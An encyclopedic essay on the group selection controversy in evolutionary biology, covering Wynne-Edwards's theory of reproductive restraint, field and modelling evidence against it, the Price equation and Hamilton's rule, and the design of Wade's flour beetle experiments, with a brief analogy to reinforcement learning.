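# The group selection controversy and the problem of predicting what an optimizer will produce

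## Selection, optimizers and the claim that animals limit their own breeding

The group selection controversy is a dispute in evolutionary biology over whether natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms strongly enough to shape how their members behave. It began in the 1960s, after the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards published *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that animals keep their own numbers down, partly by breeding less than they could, because populations whose members held back have outlasted populations whose members did not. Critics soon answered that selection among individuals would nearly always undo such restraint. When an experimenter in the 1970s bred flour beetles for small populations, the resulting populations were small for several reasons, including cannibalism. The episode now also interests people who train computer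 systems by trial and error, because such training keeps whatever scores well and they have to guess beforehand what that will be.

### Selection and its criterion

A gene can exist in several versions, called alleles. Suppose one allele makes a deer run a little faster than the rest of its herd. Faster deer escape predators more often, so on average they leave more fawns. Many of those fawns inherit the allele, and over the generations the herd gets faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with a similar example. An individual's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave. Individual selection is the genetic change that follows when some individuals leave more offspring than others in the same group.

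Group selection is genetic change that comes about because some groups survive, or found new groups, more often than others. Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* describes an example in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. When the bacteria live in a liquid, they soon use up the oxygen except in a thin layer near the surface. Some cells carry a mutation that makes them secrete a polymer, which binds cells together into a floating mat. Making the polymer takes energy. A cell that makes none floats just as well and can use the energy to divide, so cells that make no polymer increase within each mat. If they become too common, the mat sinks and all its cells die. Mats that keep enough polymer-makers stay afloat, grow and split into daughter mats. Individual selection within mats therefore acts against the polymer-making allele, while group selection among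 mats favors it, and the allele's fate depends on which works faster.

Biologists call the polymer-makers altruists because they define altruism as behaviour that lowers the fitness of the individual performing it and raises the fitness of others. The definition does not involve motives, so it can apply to a bacterium. A bird that exhausts itself feeding its own chicks is not an altruist in this sense, because fitness is measured by surviving offspring.

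Natural selection is an example of an optimizer, a process that repeatedly keeps what scores better on some criterion. This selection criterion determines which variants stay, regardless of what an onlooker hopes. For the deer, it is the number of surviving fawns. Speed is one way to raise that number, and sharper hearing or a better-hidden coat would have counted just as much.

Training a neural network is another example. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes so as to earn more reward in future. The reward function is the rule that assigns the reward, and the policy is the rule the trained system uses to choose its actions. Engineers supply the reward function and training produces a policy, much as a breeder supplies a criterion by keeping only the fastest dogs and selection produces the later generations.

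### How a population might regulate itself

Wynne-Edwards held a chair at Aberdeen, where a research group on red grouse developed, and Newton (1999), in *In Memoriam*, counts him among the greatest natural historians of his generation. He began from a real puzzle. Animals can multiply far faster than their food does, yet *Population Control in Animals* (1964), the popular version of his theory in Scientific American, reports that most species keep fairly constant numbers.

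Wynne-Edwards rejected the obvious explanation, that hunger removes the surplus animals, because he thought hunger came too late. A fishing fleet that takes all it can this year leaves too few fish to breed, and its catches stay poor for years. He argued that animals that ate all they could would wreck their food supply in the same way, and their population would crash. To last, a population would have to stop growing while there was still food left, so the animals would need a way to limit their numbers before starvation did, and a way to tell when to do it.

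Wynne-Edwards argued that social behaviour limits animal populations. Territories cap the number of occupants in a given area, and dominance hierarchies determine which animals go without. He thought population control was the main function of such behaviour, whereas other biologists had seen it as a side effect.

Wynne-Edwards's more original proposal was that many communal gatherings let animals gauge their own density. He coined the term "epideictic displays" for these gatherings. Braestrup (1963), in *The Functions of Communal Displays*, quotes Wynne-Edwards's account of starlings in winter. During the day, each bird finds out how much food there is. In the evening, it flies to a shared roost, joins in an excited mass display, and gets an impression of how many other birds have to live off the same area. It then stays or moves on depending on both the food supply and the number of birds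 sharing it. At leks, the arenas where males of some species gather to display and mate, Wynne-Edwards supposed that males could also regulate births directly, by refusing to mate once they had fertilized enough hens.

A bird that moves on, or a male that turns a hen away, may leave fewer offspring as a result. Wynne-Edwards recognized this, and in a 1963 article in *Nature* he wrote that the chief obstacle to his theory was the widespread assumption that natural selection can only promote the fecundity of individuals. He answered that populations that limit their breeding persist, while those without limits exhaust their habitat and disappear, so restraint spreads over long periods even though individuals that show it leave fewer offspring. He was also claiming more than that group selection happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the process in which some groups outdo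 others from the accumulation of traits that function for the group's benefit. Territories, roosts and leks that exist to regulate numbers would be elaborate examples of such traits.

Braestrup, a Danish zoologist, doubted that the gauge could work. Even if a starling can sense whether 160,000 or 200,000 birds have come to the roost, the number is useless unless the bird also knows how large an area they came from, and the flocks arrive from every direction. The lek is a worse gauge. Hens of the species in question often lay again after losing a clutch, so a busy season may mean that there are many hens or that predators have robbed many nests. The males never visit the nests, so they cannot tell which, and if predators are the cause, holding back from breeding would be exactly the wrong response. Braestrup complained more generally that Wynne-Edwards had collected facts that might support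 his hypothesis and too few that could have refuted it.

Yet Braestrup accepted group selection in principle, and a few pages after sharply criticizing the 1962 book, he used it to explain the behavior of ruffs, wading birds that display on arenas. Some male ruffs are largely white, and the other males let them onto their display spots without a fight. Braestrup thought that the white males served the group by making the arena conspicuous, and that only selection between groups could explain why the others tolerated them.

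### Grouse, territories and seabirds

The best evidence came from the red grouse, a bird of Britain's heather moors. Males take up territories in autumn, hens settle on them, and the pairs usually stay together until after the next breeding season. Adam Watson studied two populations in north-east Scotland between 1957 and 1967 and found that 1.7% of the birds with territories disappeared over the winter, compared with 96.6% of those without. Park, Hurley and Hudson (2002), in *Territorial status and survival in red grouse Lagopus lagopus scoticus*, call this the classic study of the subject. On those moors, a social contest for territories in autumn determined how many birds would breed in spring, months before any famine. The birds left without territories were what the American ecologist Paul Errington had called the "doomed surplus".

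Park and colleagues then repeated the test with radio transmitters on 112 grouse in four populations in Speyside between 1986 and 1993. About 70% of the territorial birds survived the winter, and so did 66% of the others. Of 27 tagged birds found incubating the following spring, 10 or 11 had held no territory in autumn, depending on how strictly one defines holding. The study had at most 40 non-territorial birds, too few to rule out a modest survival advantage for territory owners, but sampling error cannot explain the difference between 66% survival and the almost zero survival that Watson found. Watson's moors had few predators and dense populations, which may account for part of the difference. He also relied on sightings of marked birds and could not always tell a dead grouse from one that had left.

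So territorial behaviour limits grouse numbers in some places and times and perhaps not in others. Later work has not dismissed this explanation. Martinez-Padilla, Redpath and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into population ecology from long-term studies of red grouse*, conclude that male aggressiveness and a parasitic worm interact to drive grouse population cycles, and that why aggressiveness rises and falls is still an open question.

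The evidence that territories limit breeding in birds generally was thinner than textbooks of the time suggested. *Territorial Behavior and Population Regulation in Birds* (Jerram Brown, 1969) reviewed it. In the most dramatic experiments, two teams shot the breeding birds in a forest in northern Maine and watched others take their place. The forest held 148 territorial males at the start of the 1949 experiment, and collectors took 420 adults within about three weeks. In the ten most common species, none of the replacements was identified as a female. The experiments therefore don't show that territories reduced the number of young, because the birds kept from breeding may have been only surplus males.

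Brown accepted that territories kept some female skylarks, European blackbirds and Australian magpies from breeding. Several of the densest populations, though, lived in towns or on farmland, where people had raised the food supply. He also pointed out that territorial behaviour can increase the number of young a population produces, because birds that fail to get a place in the best habitat often settle and breed in poorer habitat. Exclusion stops birds from breeding only when all the usable habitat is full.

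Wynne-Edwards found a different sort of evidence in seabirds, which he knew well. A fulmar lays one egg a year and usually does not start breeding until it is about nine. To him, such slow reproduction looked like restraint built into the species' life cycle.

### The idea before 1962

The idea predates Wynne-Edwards, who gave it its fullest statement. Darwin had suggested that a tribe of moral men would have an immense advantage over other tribes, even if moral men did no better than others within their own tribe. The Chicago ecologist W. C. Allee studied animal communities for three decades. The 1952 article *Social Behavior and Survival in Birds* reports that he came to think many advances in evolution may have come about through the selection of cooperating groups. According to Brown, the Finnish zoologist Olavi Kalela had fully worked out the link between territory and selection among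 populations by 1954.

Textbooks could state the idea almost without argument. Ricklefs (2000), in *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*, quotes a widely read 1949 ecology text in which Allee and his co-authors noted that birds with higher death rates tend to lay more eggs, and attributed the match to natural selection of "population units". Turchin, in *For the Good of the Species*, uses the label "naïve group selectionism" for the views of Wynne-Edwards and like-minded biologists, because they pointed to a trait's importance for the group without working out its effect on individuals. The label fits the 1949 textbook better than it fits Wynne-Edwards, who saw that the interests of individual and group could conflict but did not calculate which would prevail.

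### An optimal brood is not restraint

Much of the controversy was about how many eggs a bird lays, where two very different things can look alike to an observer. Suppose that chicks in larger broods each get less food and die more often.

| Eggs laid | Share of chicks that survive | Survivors per brood |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 35% | 2.1 |

The Oxford ornithologist David Lack held, as Ricklefs recounts, that the normal clutch is the one that yields the most young surviving to become parents, and that individual selection keeps it there. On this theory, a bird that lays four eggs when it could have laid six has not given anything up, because six eggs would have left it with fewer descendants.

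Reproductive restraint, by contrast, means having fewer surviving offspring than one could, to the benefit of others in the group. In the table, a bird shows restraint if it lays three eggs and thereby leaves food for its neighbours' chicks. This leaves it with 0.4 fewer surviving chicks per brood than it could have had. If half the birds start out laying three eggs and half four, and daughters lay as many as their mothers did, the three-egg birds make up only about 18% of the population after ten generations. Restraint can last only if something offsets that loss. Wynne-Edwards proposed that the extinction of groups that overbred did so.

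Alexander Skutch, a naturalist who knew the birds of tropical America well, missed this point. Tropical birds lay small clutches, and Skutch argued in 1949 that they produce just enough young to replace the adults that die. He imagined a mutation for higher fecundity in a population that is already full. The mutation would not help any bird escape its enemies or find food, so he concluded that it "is of no advantage to any individual". But selection favors the mutation if it leaves more copies of itself in the next generation, even if it does not help its bearer in these ways. Lack replied that tropical birds raise all the offspring they can as well as all they need.

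Skutch also had observations to support him. He noted that parents do not search for food without pause, and that they bring more when the nestlings demand more. Individual selection alone could explain this apparent restraint. Reginald Moreau, the third ornithologist in Ricklefs's history, had pointed out in 1944 that a brood of five might strain the parents more than a brood of four, and so shorten their lives that they raised fewer young in total. He added that a bigger brood might attract disproportionately more predators. Either effect would favour a clutch smaller than the parents could feed. Lack thought food supply was the main limit and misread Moreau as believing that birds limit their clutches for the good of the population, but Lack conceded that any cause of death that rises with brood size would reduce the best clutch size.

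To demonstrate restraint, an observer has to count surviving offspring over whole lifetimes and show that birds which bred less left fewer. The fulmar's single egg is not enough evidence, because a long-lived bird that risks little in any one year may leave more young in the end. The grouse are not evidence of restraint either. A male without a territory who takes one over as soon as the owner dies was not abstaining; the owner had shut him out and gained by it. Data of this kind can show that behaviour limits a population's numbers without showing whether any animal gave up offspring for the benefit of the others.

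Wynne-Edwards reasoned that selection for the survival of groups would produce animals that limit their own breeding. Such an inference can fail because selection acts mainly on another criterion, here the number of offspring each individual leaves. It can also fail when the experimenter sets the criterion. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, kept parasitic wasps in groups of five females and selected the groups that produced the most adult offspring for a standard amount of food. He predicted, from earlier experiments of similar design, that the populations would grow. Their average size did not increase, but the sex ratio of the broods changed. A line can fail to respond simply because it lacks the right inherited variation, so one disappointing result proves little. But anyone who breeds beetles, writes a reward function or explains why a fulmar lays one egg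 faces the same question of how well people can predict what optimizing a given criterion will produce.

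## The case against the claim: individual advantage and the arithmetic of groups

In 1887 C. L. Phillips took eggs from the nest of a flicker, an American woodpecker, as the bird laid them. She laid 71 in 72 days, though flickers normally stop at eight to ten. Rogers (2013), in the university lecture *Group Selection*, uses the case to ask why a bird stops so far short of what she can lay if selection favors those who reproduce most. Wynne-Edwards had tried to solve this puzzle. His critics replied that individual selection already explains it, and that group selection, though possible, would rarely be strong enough to produce restraint.

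### Lack's broods

Lack thought that laying eggs took little effort compared with raising chicks. The flicker could lay 71 eggs because she never had to feed 71 chicks. In *The Natural Regulation of Animal Numbers* (1954), he tested his theory of clutch size using records from Switzerland. Ornithologists there had put leg rings on thousands of nestling starlings and noted how many shared each nest, so Lack could compare how many birds from broods of each size turned up months later. If starlings were having fewer chicks than they could raise, larger broods should have yielded more survivors. But broods of five, the most common size, yielded about as many survivors as broods of six or seven.

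That comparison has a weakness, because the starlings that lay six eggs may be the ones that can feed six. Christopher Perrins, a colleague of Lack's at Oxford, avoided this problem by adding chicks to the nests of swifts, which usually raise two or three. Pairs with four chicks had fewer surviving young than pairs with the normal number.

Lack was wrong that the most common clutch size is always the most productive. Great tits near Oxford most often lay eight or nine eggs, though larger clutches yield more surviving young on average. Mark Boyce and Perrins showed in 1987 that individual selection can explain this apparent restraint, because large clutches do especially badly in bad years. Suppose one line of birds doubles every year, while another multiplies by 3.5 in a good year and only replaces itself in a bad one. The second line has the higher yearly average, 2.25 against 2, but after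 one good year and one bad year it has grown 3.5-fold and the first line fourfold. Great tits that lay smaller clutches can likewise leave more descendants in the long run, so they are not sacrificing anything for their neighbours.

### Maynard Smith's haystacks

Lack's evidence was about particular birds. The British biologist John Maynard Smith asked whether restraint could spread even in a population well suited to group selection, and in *Nature* in 1964 he described an imaginary population of mice living in haystacks. The model is still in use. In *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations*, Fog includes it among the scenarios in a free simulation program.

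Each year runs as follows.

1. A single fertilized female settles in each new haystack, so all its mice descend from one couple.
2. Her descendants breed there for several generations. Some mice are timid and eat no more than they need, while others are aggressive and eat more. A mouse is timid only if both its copies of the gene are the timid allele.
3. Where both alleles are present, aggressive mice outbreed timid ones. Maynard Smith assumed that by the end of the season the timid allele has vanished from every mixed haystack.
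4. An all-timid haystack has wasted less food, so it ends the season with more mice.
5. The haystacks disappear, the mice mix and mate, and fertilized females look for new haystacks.

A founding couple carries four copies of the gene, and all four must be timid for the haystack to stay timid. If half the alleles in the population are timid and the mice mate at random, this happens in one haystack out of sixteen. The other fifteen send out only aggressive mice. The one timid haystack has to produce as many mice as those fifteen combined for the timid allele to keep its share of the population. If only a tenth of the alleles are timid, one haystack in 10,000 stays timid, and it has to produce about 1,100 times as many mice as an aggressive one. Even when nearly every mouse is timid, the advantage has to be about fourfold, because a single aggressive allele makes a haystack aggressive even if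 the other three founding alleles are timid.

A new allele for restraint therefore has almost no chance unless something brings its carriers together. Mating inside the home haystack before the mice disperse would help, because timid mice would then tend to mate with each other. David Sloan Wilson, an American biologist who has defended group selection since the 1970s, objected to the third step, in which Maynard Smith counted all timid mice in mixed haystacks as lost. If a haystack lasts only a few generations, many mixed haystacks will still contain timid mice at the end of the season. The objection is fair, and it makes the conditions for restraint easier to meet, although timid mice still lose ground in every mixed haystack.

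### Williams and the burden of proof

George C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, turned such doubts into a general rule in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He wrote that a biologist explaining a trait should presume that "the simplest form of natural selection" is enough until there is clear evidence against it. Selection among individuals is simpler than selection among groups, so anyone who invokes group selection must first show that individual selection can't explain the trait.

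Williams thought group selection was possible. Wilson (2024), in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, separates two claims in Williams's book. The theoretical claim is that only selection among groups can make a trait evolve *because* it benefits the group, and that selection within groups tends to undermine such traits. The empirical claim is that selection among groups is almost always weaker than selection within them. Wilson accepts the theoretical claim but rejects the empirical one. He also reports that Williams later changed his mind about some traits, including the virulence of diseases.

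Under the theoretical claim, showing that a trait benefits a group is not enough to show that it evolved for that purpose. In Wilson's example, beavers flood land and create ponds where many other species live. The flooding protects beavers from predators on land, which is enough to explain the dams. Beavers also eat the most palatable trees and leave those full of tannins, which leach into the water and slow the cycling of nutrients. If the pond does benefit other species overall, the benefit may be a side effect. Showing otherwise would require evidence that whole ponds had competed and that this competition outweighed selection among beavers.

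Williams's rule assigns the burden of proof but does not show what happened in any particular case. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, points out that a trait can have several plausible histories and need not have followed the most plausible one. A biologist who follows the rule will never credit group selection with a trait that individual selection could also have produced, even if both were at work. This limitation matters less for restraint than for most traits, since restraint by definition leaves the individual with fewer surviving offspring. For restraint, the question is how strong selection among groups has to be to produce it.

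### When restraint spreads

We can calculate the answer exactly with a small model. Let *p* be the share of restrainers in a group. Their restraint leaves more food for everyone, which raises each member's fitness from 1 to 1 + *bp*, where *b* is the benefit each would get if the whole group held back. Restraint also lowers a restrainer's own fitness by *c*, to 1 + *bp* − *c*. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with 80% restrainers and the other with 20%, and that *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2.

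| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of restrainers before | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Fitness of restrainers | 1.6 | 1.0 | |
| Fitness of the others | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Average fitness | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Share of restrainers after | 0.780 | 0.172 | 0.529 |

Restrainers become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more restrainers grows faster and makes up a larger part of the next generation. If the cost of restraint rises to 0.4, their share falls to 0.757 in group A and 0.143 in group B, and their overall share also falls, to 0.492.

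The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects. It is an identity, true of any population whose parents and offspring one can count. For a trait that offspring inherit unchanged, it has this form:

*average fitness × change in overall share = covariance, across groups, of group fitness and share of restrainers + average of (group fitness × change in share within the group)*

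The first term on the right is the part due to differences between groups. A group's average fitness is 1 + (*b* − *c*)*p*, since everyone gets the benefit and a share *p* pays the cost. Its covariance with *p* is therefore (*b* − *c*)*V*<sub>B</sub>, where *V*<sub>B</sub> is the variance of *p* between groups. The second term is the part due to differences within groups. In a group with share *p*, group fitness times the change in share works out at −*cp*(1 − *p*), and averaging this over the groups gives −*cV*<sub>W</sub>, where *V*<sub>W</sub> is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance within groups. So

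*average fitness × change = (b − c)V*<sub>B</sub> *− cV*<sub>W</sub>

The two variances add up to the total variance, and F_ST is the share of the total that lies between groups, so *V*<sub>B</sub> is F_ST times the total. Substituting this gives

*average fitness × change = total variance × (b × F_ST − c)*

Restraint spreads when *c*/*b* is less than F_ST. In the example, *V*<sub>B</sub> is 0.09 and *V*<sub>W</sub> is 0.16, so F_ST is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. With *c* = 0.2, restraint gains 0.072 from differences between the groups and loses 0.032 within them. At *c* = 0.36, the gain and the loss are both 0.0576, and above that value, restraint declines. Rogers (1990), in *Group Selection by Selective Emigration*, writes the condition as *c*/*b* < F_ST/(1 − F_ST), which is equivalent because his *b* is the benefit minus the cost.

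The figures so far cover one generation. If groups A and B continue in isolation, with *c* = 0.2, the overall share of restrainers rises to about 0.60 after five generations as group A grows. By then most of the population is in group A, where the restrainers' share is falling. The overall share drops below one half by the eleventh generation and keeps falling. Restraint can last only if something keeps recreating the differences between groups.

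Chance alone makes groups differ slightly. If groups of *n* members form at random in each generation, and each member carries one copy of the gene, F_ST is about 1/*n*, and restraint spreads if *c* < *b*/*n*. But *b*/*n* is the benefit that a restrainer gets back from its own restraint. So in randomly formed groups, the allele spreads only if an individual's restraint gives that individual a net benefit.

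Groups in real populations differ far less than the two groups in the table. Rogers's figures for villages and camps in several human societies imply an F_ST of about 0.007 among one set of !Kung groups in southern Africa, which average 140 people, and about 0.065 among the Gainj of New Guinea, whose groups average 34. The benefit has to be well over a hundred times the cost among these !Kung groups and about fifteen times the cost among the Gainj.

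### What the models of the 1970s required

Theorists spent the decade after Williams's book working out what could keep groups different from one another. Most of their models have many small groups living apart, with individual selection working against altruists inside each. A group can become entirely altruistic only by luck, when its few selfish members happen to leave no offspring, and it stays that way until a selfish migrant arrives. Selfish groups die out more often, and altruists may resettle the places they leave empty. Altruism can spread this way only if groups are small enough for luck to outweigh selection and migrants are rare enough for altruistic groups to last.

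Richard Levins showed in 1970 that the extinction of groups could in principle maintain an altruistic allele, provided groups died out fast enough to offset the altruists' losses within them. In 1973 Scott Boorman and Paul Levitt modeled a large, stable population with small, short-lived ones around its edge. Altruism could take hold at the edge, but only if extinction there was severe and spared the altruistic populations. In Bruce Levin and William Kilmer's 1974 simulations, altruism generally needed groups of fewer than 25 breeding animals, often closer to ten, and migration of no more than about 5% per generation.

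Michael Gilpin's 1975 model came closest to the case Wynne-Edwards had in mind. In the model, predators can overeat their prey. Up to a point, greedier predators do their group little harm, but beyond that point the prey population collapses and the predators starve. A small difference in greed between two groups can therefore determine which one dies out, and this makes group selection much stronger than in a model where harm builds up gradually. Even so, group selection still required the predator groups to be small and well isolated.

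In a 1976 review, Maynard Smith reduced the problem to the average number of altruistic groups that migrants from one selfish group take over before the selfish group dies out. If that number is above one, selfishness spreads from group to group, and altruism survives only if it is below one. Because a group may last for many generations, successful migration must be very rare for altruism to survive.

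Rogers's lecture gives simpler reasons to expect the same result. Selection requires variation, and migration reduces the variation between groups while leaving plenty among individuals. Selection among groups is also slower, because selection can act only as fast as its units are replaced, and a group may last for dozens of individual generations.

Not every model requires low migration, however. Rogers's 1990 model has no extinction. Instead, groups with more altruists send out more emigrants, a mechanism that the American geneticist Sewall Wright had proposed decades earlier. Migration makes groups more alike, but it also spreads the genes of successful groups. On balance, more migration helped altruism slightly, but group size mattered far more. Whatever the pattern of migration, altruism spread only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded a number about equal to the group's size. When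 relatives moved together, the required ratio might fall to a third of that, which in a group of a hundred is still more than thirty.

In 1978 Wynne-Edwards wrote that theorists generally agreed there was no credible model in which slow group selection could overtake the faster spread of selfish genes, and added, "I therefore accept their opinion." But in *Evolution Through Group Selection* (1986) he argued for his original theory again, drawing heavily on the Aberdeen work on red grouse.

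### The figures in Yudkowsky's essay

Many readers outside biology know this arithmetic from *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence. The post gives the condition *c*/*b* < F_ST and quotes results from a simulation. In the first run, altruism reduces fitness by 3%, and groups made up entirely of altruists are twice as fit as entirely selfish ones. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of those that die. Altruists and selfish individuals then coexist, but any one of three changes shifts the outcome toward selfishness.

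| Run | Benefit ÷ cost | Group size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 33 | 25 | Both types persist |
| Groups twice as large | 33 | 50 | Selfish type takes over |
| Cost raised to 6% | 17 | 25 | Selfish type takes over |
| Benefit halved | 17 | 25 | Selfish type takes over, or nearly |

Yudkowsky credits the numbers only to "this simulation", with a link. The book version of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* cites a 1975 paper by D. S. Wilson for the condition on costs and benefits but has no reference for the simulation. The best candidate is a model that Henry Harpending and Alan Rogers published in 1987 and Rogers extended in 1990. In that model births, deaths and migration happen continuously, which fits Yudkowsky's description of migrants replacing the dead, and the two types can coexist. All four results also agree with Rogers's rule of thumb, since altruists survive only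 in the run where the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the group size. But other models of the same kind could give similar numbers. The source may instead be *Group Selection Revealed!*, a teaching program that Haven Wiley released in January 2006 and that is still available on Wiley's *Evoprograms* page.

The essay's argument does not depend on these particular numbers. Yudkowsky argues that uneaten rabbits go to whichever foxes find them, including the cubs of foxes that did not hold back, so a gene for restraint can survive only if its benefits go mainly to other carriers. He thinks the dispute was settled by the evidence that predators do not restrain their breeding and that their populations often crash, rather than by the mathematics.

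### Kin, groups and the same inequality

The paper that Yudkowsky's book cites began the revival of group selection. In D. S. Wilson's 1975 model, groups do not have to die out or stay isolated for long. Individuals mix across the whole population every generation but spend part of their lives in small "trait groups", where they affect one another. An example would be caterpillars that share a leaf and later fly off as moths.

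When trait groups form at random, the earlier result holds, and an allele spreads only if the behaviour gives its bearer a net benefit. Such behaviour can still look generous. In a group of five with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, a lone restrainer gives every member 0.2, itself included, and loses 0.1. It is better off than if it had not held back, but worse off than its four companions. Wilson called this weak altruism. Two people who agree about every birth and death can still describe it differently. Someone who compares the animal with its companions will say that group selection favoured it, while someone who compares it with what it would otherwise have had will say that it served its own interest.

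Strong altruism, which leaves its bearer worse off by both comparisons, can spread only if altruists meet one another more often than they would by chance. The most common reason is kinship. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that an altruistic trait spreads when cost divided by benefit is less than *r*, the relatedness between the altruist and those it helps. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a trait for helping siblings spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Maynard Smith named this process "kin selection" in his haystack paper, where he presented it as an alternative to group selection.

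Hamilton's rule and the condition from the Price equation are the same inequality, with *r* in one and F_ST in the other. Goodnight argues that Hamilton's relatedness is, more generally, the proportion of variance among groups. Family ties and limited dispersal can both increase it. Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023), writing about altruism in microbes, likewise treat kin selection and selection at several levels as cases of one principle. Hamilton had adopted Price's method by 1975.

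The match is exact only under simplifying assumptions, one of which is that each additional altruist adds the same benefit. This assumption often fails, since three animals, for example, may be too few to drive off a predator that five could repel. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) analyzes benefits that do not simply add up. It finds that under some biologically realistic conditions, altruism can then spread from rarity even though relatedness within groups is modest, without the tiny groups and very low migration that earlier theorists thought necessary. It concludes that the usual pessimism came partly from studying only the additive case.

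Other refinements make altruism look harder to evolve. *The cancellation effect at the group level* examines what happens when cooperative groups compete mainly with one another. Emigrants from a thriving group gain less by settling among other thriving groups than by displacing selfish ones. The usual calculation of how large the benefit must be for altruism to evolve assumes that every group competes with every other, so it underestimates the benefit needed in these populations.

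The equation also leaves out heredity. Wade (1984) showed that Price's equations fully describe how selection changes a trait within one generation, but predicting the next generation requires an assumption about how much of the change offspring inherit. The models of the 1970s mostly assumed that each gene adds a fixed amount to a trait, and that survivors from different groups mix before forming new ones. Goodnight thinks these assumptions help explain why laboratory populations have responded to group selection more strongly than the models predicted. If a new group descends from a single parent group, differences between groups can build up over generations, and combinations of genes that work well together are more likely to stay together.

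### What critics and defenders still dispute

By the early 2000s the two sides agreed on most of the mathematics, so much of the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2012 essay for the website Edge, *The False Allure of Group Selection*, is about how the term is used. Pinker objected to applying it to cases where relatives or reciprocating partners prosper together, because the ordinary theory of gene selection already covers both. He wanted to reserve it for cases where groups are selected the way organisms are, by leaving more copies of themselves. In a reply, *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, John Tooby supported him and feared that respectable new models would bring discredited ideas back with them.

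Defenders reply that selection within groups and selection between groups are worth separating because they can favor opposite traits. D. S. Wilson and Edward O. Wilson argued in 2007 that later research had undermined the rejection of the 1960s. ProSocial World (2017) repeats their summary: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups, altruistic groups beat selfish groups". One of D. S. Wilson's examples is the water strider, an insect that skates on ponds. Omar Eldakar formed groups of six males and six females, varying the mix of aggressive and passive males. Aggressive males mated more than passive males in the same group. But they harassed the females, who then fed less and laid fewer eggs, so groups whose males were mostly passive produced more young. When the insects could move freely, females gathered around the passive males, which kept the groups different from one another.

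In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues (2025) defend multilevel selection, the view that selection acts at several levels at once, by counting published studies. They searched 2,950 articles and found 280 with what they call empirical support, of which 180 were laboratory experiments and 100 were field studies. But they counted a study as support if it explicitly measured levels of selection, whether or not the higher level turned out to be stronger. Many of the experiments also involved a breeder choosing which groups would reproduce. These experiments show that groups can respond to selection, but not how often selection acts on groups in nature.

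Twenty-five of the studies are more relevant to the argument because they used contextual analysis, which separately estimates how an individual's fitness depends on its own traits and on those of its group. In these studies, selection was similarly strong at both levels. This contradicts Williams's belief that group selection is almost always weaker, at least for the traits people have chosen to measure. But perhaps few of those traits are altruistic, and group and individual selection may favor the same thing.

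Whether a study finds group selection can also depend on its method. If one herd of deer has more fast animals than another, and no deer gains anything from having fast neighbours, the faster herd leaves more fawns, so the Price equation assigns part of the change to differences between groups. Contextual analysis finds no group selection there, because only a deer's own speed matters. If every herd must instead leave the same number of fawns, the Price equation's between-group part is zero. Yet Goodnight shows that contextual analysis then finds group selection, since a deer of a given speed does worse among faster companions. Dimond argues that the controversy has lasted so long partly because it is several related debates, in which people use the same words for different things.

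*Simulation of group selection models* (Fog, 2026) returned to the original question of when altruism can overcome individual selection. It compared the classic scenarios, including islands whose groups die out, haystacks, and groups that send out different numbers of migrants. In these simulations, genetic group selection could not override individual selection under realistic conditions for humans and most other animals. The likely exceptions were some parasites and the insects that live in colonies with sterile workers. This is compatible with the review by Marín and colleagues, because selection can act measurably on groups in hundreds of studies and still seldom be strong enough to spread a trait that individual selection opposes.

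Even committed defenders of group selection do not defend Wynne-Edwards's use of it. Goodnight, who has run group selection experiments, counts the self-regulation of population size among the "dismal failures" of explaining traits by higher-level selection, though he counts female-biased sex ratios among its stunning successes.

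## What happened when flour beetles were selected for small populations

Most theorists in the 1970s expected selection among groups to overcome selection within them only where groups were small, isolated and quick to die out. Michael Wade, an American biologist then at the University of Chicago, set up groups of that kind in vials of flour. He reported the results in *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976) and *An Experimental Study of Group Selection* (1977), and discussed them again in a third paper in 1979. In one line he bred only from the smallest populations, and the populations became small. Some of the beetles managed this by eating one another's young, though popular accounts imply that all of them did.

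### Forty-eight vials, counted every 37 days

The red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, breeds in stored grain, and a whole population can live in a small container of flour. Larvae and adults eat the flour, but they also eat eggs and pupae. *Natural Selection and Adaptation* (2009), a chapter of an evolution textbook, describes the design closely enough that a reader could repeat it:

1. For each line, put 16 adults from a common stock into each of 48 vials of flour.
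2. Leave the vials for 37 days while a new generation grows up.
3. Count the adults in each vial.
4. Choose which vials will supply founders, using the rule for that line. Move the founders to fresh flour in sets of 16 until there are 48 vials again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been nine counts, which takes about eleven months.

The lines differ only in the rule at step 4.

| Line | Vials that supply the founders |
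|---|---|
| High | Those with the most adults |
| Low | Those with the fewest adults |
| Control | Every vial, each founding one new vial |
| Random extinction | Vials drawn by chance |

In the control line, each vial founds the same number of new vials, so there is no group selection, although the beetles inside each vial still compete. In the random-extinction line, some vials die out and others replace them, as in the selected lines, but population size doesn't determine which. Comparing the four lines therefore separates the effect of selecting vials by population size from the effects of competition inside vials and of losing vials.

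Wade selected whole vials rather than individual beetles, judging them by the number of adults on the day of the count. He set no requirement about eggs, uneaten flour or the beetles' behaviour, so a vial could qualify for the low line however it came to have few adults that day.

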